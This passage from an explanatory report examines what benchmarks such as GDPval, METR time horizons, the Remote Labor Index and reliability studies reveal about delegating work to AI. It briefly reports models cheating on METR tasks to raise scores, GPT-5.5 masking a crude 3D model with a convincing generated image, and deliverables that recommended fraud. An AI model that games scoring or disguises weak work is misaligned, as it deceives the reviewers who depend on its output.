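where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work, H the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough. On the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as the expert. But its win rate was 39.0%, so the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Delegating to a model that was 90 times as fast as the expert saved her 11% of her time.

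Delegation saves time whenever w exceeds (M + R) / H, which here is about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. If she could accept a model's work 85% of the time and still took as long to review it, the expected time would be about 174 minutes. She would spend most of that checking, so faster checking would help her more than a better model.

The formula leaves out the damage done by errors that reviewers miss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. About half were acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% of ratings the new grader judged the model's version better. About 29% were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, no more than about 2 in 100 of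 its deliverables were catastrophic. An employer would want to know whether professionals make such mistakes less often, but graders didn't rate the experts' losing deliverables in the same way.

GDPval also leaves out much of what happens before a professional starts to write. Each request contains all the context the model needs, and the model submits its work once, without feedback. It excludes tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. When the researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

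A manager can make up for some of this by writing a brief as complete as a GDPval request. For a bounded task with such a brief, a high score on similar tasks is good evidence that the system will produce something usable. The score is much weaker evidence if she tells the system to "look into why sales fell in March". An intern with that instruction would probably ask someone in the sales department, and GDPval doesn't test this because its tasks include no colleagues to ask.

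The benchmark compares models with experienced professionals, so it also doesn't measure how they compare with interns. A model that loses most of these comparisons might still produce better reports than any intern, while a model that wins most of them might be worse than an intern at finding out what the report is supposed to be about.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Employers already have tests that predict how well people will do in a job, and giving those tests to AI systems seems natural. Anthropic did this with the take-home test for applicants to its performance engineering team, which makes software run faster on particular chips. In November 2025, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher within the two-hour limit than any human candidate.

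Anthropic said it had let Claude make several attempts in parallel and select from among them, an important difference from human candidates, who have two hours for a single attempt. Even under the same conditions, the comparison wouldn't have shown that Claude could do the job. Anthropic said the test measures technical ability and judgement under time pressure, but not collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years.

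Those omissions matter less when the candidate is a person. An engineer who can speed up unfamiliar code in two hours has usually spent years on real projects, where she learned to make sense of vague requests and to be suspicious when a program suddenly runs ten times as fast. The employer gets these untested abilities along with the skill the test measures, and can use interviews and references to catch the exceptions. But a developer can train a model to optimise code without giving it any of these other abilities.

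Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, make the same argument about the bar exam. They write that the understanding people need to pass carries over to legal practice, but that for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself". That goes too far, because given the common factor among AI models, a high score on the take-home test is evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 would also beat weaker models at other programming work.

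An employer can check whether a hiring test works by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance. The same method would work for models. Anthropic could give several models the same month of engineering tasks and see whether those with higher test scores did better work. If they did, the test would be a valid way to choose between models. To use it to choose between a model and an applicant, the company would also need to show that the test measures the same ability in the same way for both, which is called measurement invariance.

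Anthropic could no longer use the test to hire people, because candidates were allowed to use AI tools and a strong submission might be mostly Claude's work. In January 2026, Tristan Hume, who designed the test, described how he had replaced it. The old version resembled the job: candidates optimised code for a simulated chip. In the new one, they solve puzzles with a tiny, very restrictive set of programming instructions, chosen to be unlike anything in a model's training data, and build their own debugging tools.

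Hume acknowledged that the new test is less realistic. Anthropic accepted this to keep a test that identifies good engineers. This can make sense for people, because those who are good at strange puzzles may well be good at the job too. But the new test would be a poor way to decide which engineering tasks to give a model. The old test is a better guide because it involved optimising code for a chip, which the team might want to delegate.

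### Equal scores, different errors

Suppose a research manager has an intern who checks statistical reports for mistakes, and she is considering an AI system for the same work. She gives both a report with 20 known mistakes, and each finds ten. Both score 50%, whether or not they found the same ten. If they did, she can use whichever is cheaper. If only three mistakes are on both lists, replacing the intern means missing seven that he would have caught and catching seven that he would have missed. Using both would catch 17 of the 20.

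*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small overlaps of this kind do occur. The study used 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan, in which students had fitted a model of a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, to real data. About five other students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four AI agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports and code.

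On average, each agent found between 32% and 36% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. Most of the agents' points were ones no human reviewer had made. The agents were good at finding code that ran without an error but computed the wrong thing. In one project, the students' code used the number of people currently infected where it should probably have counted new infections. All four agents caught this, while the human reviewers noticed only that something seemed wrong with how the model handled noise.

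Human reviewers raised 271 problems that all four agents missed. More than half of these concerned the meaning of a statistical result or the logic of the argument. In one report, for example, researchers rejected a hypothesis based on a statistical test and then drew a positive conclusion from the same result. Giving an agent a checklist changed which problems it found but did not detectably raise its overlap with the human reviewers.

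Lee and colleagues measured how much the people's and agents' comments overlapped. They did not score the two on a common scale, so the study doesn't show that they were equally good. Some of the agents' extra points may also have been wrong. An AI system matched the two sets of comments, and when the researchers checked its matches, they judged 75% clearly correct, 7.4% incorrect, and the rest debatable.

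Two human reviewers of the same paper also often raise different points, so a low overlap isn't unique to AI. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of journal articles in which AI feedback overlapped with a human reviewer's comments about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped with each other. The kinds of problem the reviewers find are therefore better evidence than the percentage of overlap. A manager who replaces one student reviewer with another will probably lose some findings of every kind, while one who replaces the students with these agents will mostly lose the comments about whether the conclusions make sense.

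Benchmark designers could show such differences by publishing the errors as well as the scores. Bean and colleagues recommend that every benchmark include an analysis of how models fail. If designers also analyzed how the people in the baseline fail, a manager could see which faults her intern would catch but the system would miss, and check for those herself.

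## Measuring AI by how long the work takes people

OpenAI described the work of its research intern by how long it would take a skilled researcher, and GDPval's graders preferred models' work less often as tasks got longer. A measure based on task length would be convenient for managers, who can usually estimate a task's length before they delegate it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has developed such a measure, called a time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means METR predicted that the model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long.

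METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work on its own. It adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and are asked to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

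METR then runs each model six times on every task and scores the results automatically. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated to get a high score. Finally, METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the time horizon for any success rate p:

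time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The time horizon is h at a 50% success rate and h × (1/4)^(1/β) at an 80% success rate.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model has an h of 4 hours and a β of 1. Its predicted success rates are:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The model's 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. Its 90% time horizon is only 27 minutes.

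The method combines a person's speed with a model's success rate. It leaves out how often the people succeeded, because only their successful attempts count towards a task's length. Some people may have failed too, so a 50% time horizon of four hours doesn't show that the model is less reliable than a person on four-hour tasks.

### Estimates from 2025 to 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 software and research tasks, from very short software actions to long machine learning projects. The best models' 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest model, had a time horizon of about an hour.

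In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models were the same, so these changes came mostly from the choice of tasks and from chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

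The table shows estimates from the larger suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
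| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and attempts, then refitting the curve to each sample. The intervals for strong models are wide because the suite has few tasks that those models fail. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week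 and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already a problem in January, when METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Timing people takes a lot of work. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, even the incomplete human times for two of the original task sets took several researcher-years to collect. So there is less evidence about what people can do within longer time horizons.

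*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times could matter. If the recorded times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, the time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more certain than the claim that a particular model has a time horizon of four hours rather than eight.

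### Choosing a success rate

The 80% time horizon is often much shorter than the 50% one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The gap is large because a model's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, with some short tasks being hard for it and some long ones easy. If length determined difficulty exactly, a model would complete every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and the two time horizons would be the same.

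METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore an average across tasks with very different chances of success. A manager who has watched a system succeed several times at the same kind of task can expect it to do better than 50% on the next one, but running it again on a task it has just failed will often waste time.

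The success rate a person needs for delegating to AI to save time depends largely on how long the work takes to check. By the GDPval researchers' formula, the break-even rate is roughly the checking time divided by the time the person would need to do the task. With a hypothetical model that has a four-hour time horizon, if checking takes a quarter as long as doing the task, the success rate must be above 25%, and delegating saves time on tasks of up to 12 hours. If checking takes 80% as long, delegating saves time only on tasks of less than an hour.

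When a manager can't be sure of noticing a failure, or when a mistake would do serious harm, even the 80% time horizon overstates the length of task she can safely delegate. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

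### Human time as a common scale

The main argument for time horizons is that they put very different tasks and models on one scale. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write complex programs, so a test suitable for one would be useless for the other. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that this makes ordinary benchmarks poor for forecasting, because nobody has yet built the tests that would challenge models several years from now. People can do both short and long tasks, so the time they take is a common measure for easy and hard tests.

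Lewis objects that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, and has made a similar criticism of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a clear example of this problem. It analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

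Fithian's result also makes some 80% time horizons hard to interpret. If a model's success rate is close to 80% throughout this flat region, a tiny improvement could move its 80% time horizon from 5 minutes to 25. That would not mean a manager could delegate five times as much work.

The long-run trend has been useful for predicting that rapid growth would continue, but it has recently underestimated the speed. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend would reach a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her own forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The November estimate of a working week, or about 40 hours, is between her two forecasts, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

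### From a day-long task to a day's work

Even if an AI system can do a task that takes a person eight hours, it may not be able to do an employee's work for a day. Yet people often interpret METR's graph as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes a stream of posts that use the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

One reason is that an employee's day may contain many short tasks. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. The invented model would have a 33% chance of finishing a single eight-hour task. Given eight separate one-hour tasks, it would finish 6.4 on average, and the manager could redo the rest. The model would be far more useful to her on the day of short tasks, even though either day's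 work would take a person eight hours.

The people METR timed also knew much less about the work than an employee does. METR compares them to "a new hire or freelance contractor" and says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean eight hours of an experienced professional's everyday work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* includes a small comparison between outside contractors and the maintainers of METR's own code repositories, who already knew the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve the same issues.

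Suppose a manager asks an engineer who knows the code well how long a task would take, and the engineer says two hours. By METR's ratio, a skilled outsider might need 10 to 36 hours, and the manager should compare that figure with the AI system's time horizon. Good documentation could shrink the gap for both AI systems and contractors. OpenAI's "a few days" of a skilled researcher's time is also ambiguous, because work that takes a few days for someone who knows the project could take weeks for someone who doesn't.

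METR's contractors had as little context as an intern in her first week, so in this respect the time horizon compares AI systems with new interns more than with established employees. But the contractors were experienced professionals, and most interns would take longer on the same tasks. Interns also learn the project as they go, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most office work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while jobs tend to involve other people and goals that are hard to measure. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. This gap also appears when maintainers review code that has passed its tests. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on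 METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that time horizons on real work are many times shorter than METR's trend implies, although he compares them with extrapolations from that trend, not with METR's measurements.

Time horizons also vary by domain. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A time horizon two orders of magnitude shorter than four hours would be 2.4 minutes. A manager in marketing or personnel therefore can't use a time horizon for software to decide what to delegate.

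Some work is hard to measure by how long it takes people. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are only a few tasks of this kind, so they show that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

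Epoch AI ran a more direct test with tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index. An employer could run a similar test on a few of her own finished projects, since she already knows how long the work took and what a good result looks like.

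## Tests on whole projects and repeated tries

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports earlier results from Epoch AI's tests on its own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. For these tasks, a model has to gather context as an employee would. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 65% of the scoring rubric on average. But a rubric gives partial credit, and a client who orders an eight-minute video has little use for an incomplete one. Tests on freelance work apply a stricter standard, which is whether a client accepts the finished project.

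### The Remote Labor Index

Early attempts to test AI systems as employees used simulations. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, gave agents tasks in a simulated software company. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 real projects. Most came from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers work they had already done. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. They took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and cost $633 on average.

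An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge by majority vote whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement after trying detailed checklists, because a design could satisfy every item on a list and still look unprofessional.

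At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Evaluators found about 36% of the agents' deliverables incomplete and 18% affected by corrupted files. One agent delivered 8 seconds of video instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The types of failure are a better reason to trust the low score, because problems such as corrupted files are easy to recognise.

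By July 2026 the best automation rate was about 16%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes in the full 240 projects. It also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

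Better models probably account for only part of the rise. The agents in the July tests had a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. An employer who gives the same model fewer tools and less time should expect a lower rate. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If every attempt used all of it, each accepted project would cost about $950, and someone would still have to check which attempts were good enough.

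Picking them out is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier AI systems. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times as much as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce a convincing picture of the finished room. A reviewer has to open the model file to see that the model is crude. A manager who is used to interns' work might look only at the picture, because an intern who can produce a good picture has usually built a good model first.

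### Why GDPval gives a higher level

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so differences in the scoring rule can explain little of the gap. The judging conditions may explain some of it. GDPval's graders see two unlabelled pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators use the professional's work as a reference and may look harder for faults in the model's.

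The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Much of their own benchmark is design, animation and architecture, where an agent has to use specialised software and check how the result looks or sounds. They attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their work this way.

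The freelance projects are also longer than GDPval's tasks, but length alone doesn't explain the results well. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people and found that the models' success rates did not fall with length, so a time horizon can't summarise performance on this benchmark. For example, the models can't transcribe a piece of music at all, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

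The benchmark also leaves out some work that might suit AI better. It excludes back-end software development, for example, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web-based platform. So 15.8% isn't the share of all remote work that AI can do, and 84.9% isn't the share of office work it can do. GDPval is more relevant to a manager who wants a market analysis, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to one who wants a product video.

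Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index doesn't test whether a system can work with a client or a team. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

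### Code that maintainers would merge

Coding benchmarks usually count an AI system's code as correct if it passes automated tests. An employer also needs the code to be accepted by the program's maintainers, the people who look after it. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests came from five models and addressed 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and most had passed its tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written the code.

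The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from automatic tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

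Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and some failed to fix the issue or broke something else. An intern's first attempt might well be rejected for the same reasons, but the intern would then revise it, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. A manager can use the result to plan how much review AI-written code needs, but it isn't evidence that an intern would do better.

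The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human solutions. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's code for 18 harder tasks, where the human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The acceptance rate for small fixes may not apply to changes of that size.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so those tests may reject other solutions that work. METR checked a small sample of 27 issues and found this problem in one, which is too rare to explain the gap in its own study.

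### Success on every try

A manager who hands over a weekly report needs to know how often the system will get it right week after week. Researchers measure this with success on all of *k* tries, written pass^k, which is the probability that a system completes the same task *k* times out of *k*. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then

pass^k = p^k

A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

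Some tasks are harder for a system than others, so real failures are not independent. Suppose a system always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth. Its average is still 90%, but it also completes 90% of the tasks in all eight of eight tries. If it instead always completes half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half, its average is the same, but it can be expected to complete about 58% of the tasks in all eight tries.

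GPT-5 always completed about a third of METR's 90-minute to three-hour tasks and never completed another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, its average would be 50%. Someone who assumed that every try had an independent 50% chance of success would then expect eight straight successes on 0.4% of the tasks, while the true figure would be about 33%. A manager therefore can't work out long-run reliability from an average score and needs results from repeated tries at the same task.

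Establishing very high reliability takes a lot of testing. Each weekly report needs a 99.8% chance of being right to give a 90% chance of 52 good reports in a row, assuming the tries are independent. The manager would have to see about 1,500 test reports with no failures before she could be 95% confident of that rate. Unless mistakes do little harm, she will do better to check each report.

### The Princeton reliability study

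In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests included 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model tried every task five times.

The researchers measured the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of tries at a task that succeed. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability. This is reasonable for research, but a manager also has to check the success rate, or she might choose a system that is consistently wrong.

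Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models were also sensitive to wording. The researchers rewrote each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users, and some models did noticeably worse. Most models coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out. An intern would be more likely to have trouble with a broken tool than with typos or abbreviations in an instruction.

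Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after it finished a task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA they had hardly improved at telling their successes from their failures. If a system succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its average confidence matches its success rate, but its reports don't help a manager decide which tasks to check. Someone supervising an intern relies on the intern to say which parts of the work they were unsure about.

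The study concludes that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose much faster. The overall reliability score depends partly on the researchers' choices, since agents lose points for reaching the same result by different steps or at varying cost, which many employers wouldn't mind. This doesn't undermine the finding about outcomes, which the researchers also report separately.

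Two systems with the same success rate can be very different to work with. If one always fails at the same few tasks, a manager can find them in a trial and give them to someone else, but if the other fails at random, she has to check everything it does. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a system able to succeed at everything would also be reliable, so its reliability wouldn't need separate measurement, but they say current systems are far from perfect.

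### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures consistency on much simpler tasks. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout.

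Eighteen models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer a question correctly four times in a row. If a model got five of the six right, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers contain no mistake, so the estimate is one-third. To pass a family of four questions, a model has to answer each question correctly on all four tries, which makes 16 correct answers in total.

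The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but passed only 86% of families on average. The last column of the table shows what the single-try rate would imply if all 16 tries were independent.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
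| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did much better than the independent prediction because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, though much less on particular families. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, and in most families where a leading model made any mistake, it failed just one of the four questions. So a manager who has seen a system produce the same report correctly four times has good evidence about that report, but the system could still fail on next month's version, which has a different layout.

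About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position. Letting a model reason for longer helped little with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort instead of low, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share of vision families rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A manager may therefore get more consistent calculations by running a model at higher effort, but not more consistent readings of site photographs.

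Models would probably score higher on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had got wrong during development. Scores are also rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 49.7% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, a much larger gain in consistency than the Princeton study found on longer tasks.

### How consistent people are

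People make careless mistakes too. Four people tried each original question in Humanity's First Exam, without calculators or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before they removed any questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

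If people's mistakes were independent, a 90.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. But the table shows that this calculation can be badly wrong for models, and it could be just as wrong for people. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test people repeatedly or on the variants, so their human baseline covers single tries but not consistency.

Two other studies measured people's consistency. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people the same everyday reasoning problems twice. Their accuracy on the two tries correlated at 0.60, and they broadly repeated their mistakes, so people's failures, like those of models, are not independent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared answers to differently worded versions of questions about values. People's answers agreed about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for one model and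 100% for eight others. This shows that people are not always more consistent than models, but it doesn't show that the models were more reliable at work, because questions about values have no correct answer.

None of these studies scored people on success in all of *k* tries. Humanity's First Exam shows that models are less consistent than their single-try scores suggest. It is still unknown whether models are less consistent than interns.

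People would be difficult to test under exactly the same rule, because someone who sees a question for the fourth time may remember her last answer. A manager could avoid much of this problem by using variants of a task. For example, she could give an intern and an AI system the same eight reports, each with a different planted error, and see whether either catches all eight. She should decide beforehand whether to give feedback along the way, since an intern who learns that he missed the first error will probably read the other seven reports more carefully.

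## Matching ability profiles to what a job demands

Repeated trials show how reliably a system does one kind of task, but a manager can't run them for everything she might delegate. An ability profile could replace some of this testing. It estimates the system's level on each of several abilities separately, so it shows which ones are weak, whereas the jaggedness index shows only how uneven they are. If she also knows how much of each ability a task requires, she can predict where the system is likely to fail.

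*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict she will fail at three. Knowing that she has cleared 85% of her jumps tells us much less, because we don't know how high the bars were. A benchmark score has the same problem unless someone has measured how demanding each question is.

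### How ADeLe measures demands and abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They wrote 18 scoring guides. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which make any question harder. Each guide runs from 0 (not needed) to 5+ (a very high level needed). GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 900 questions, though the human raters were five of the researchers.

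A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. That percentage would drop below 40% if the test contained many more of the hardest questions, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

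In the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how ability profiles can explain puzzling scores. A small DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands only 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5%. On the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the demands are around 4 and 5, and the model scored 13.3%. It did slightly worse on the science benchmark GPQA than on the easy part of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning, because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

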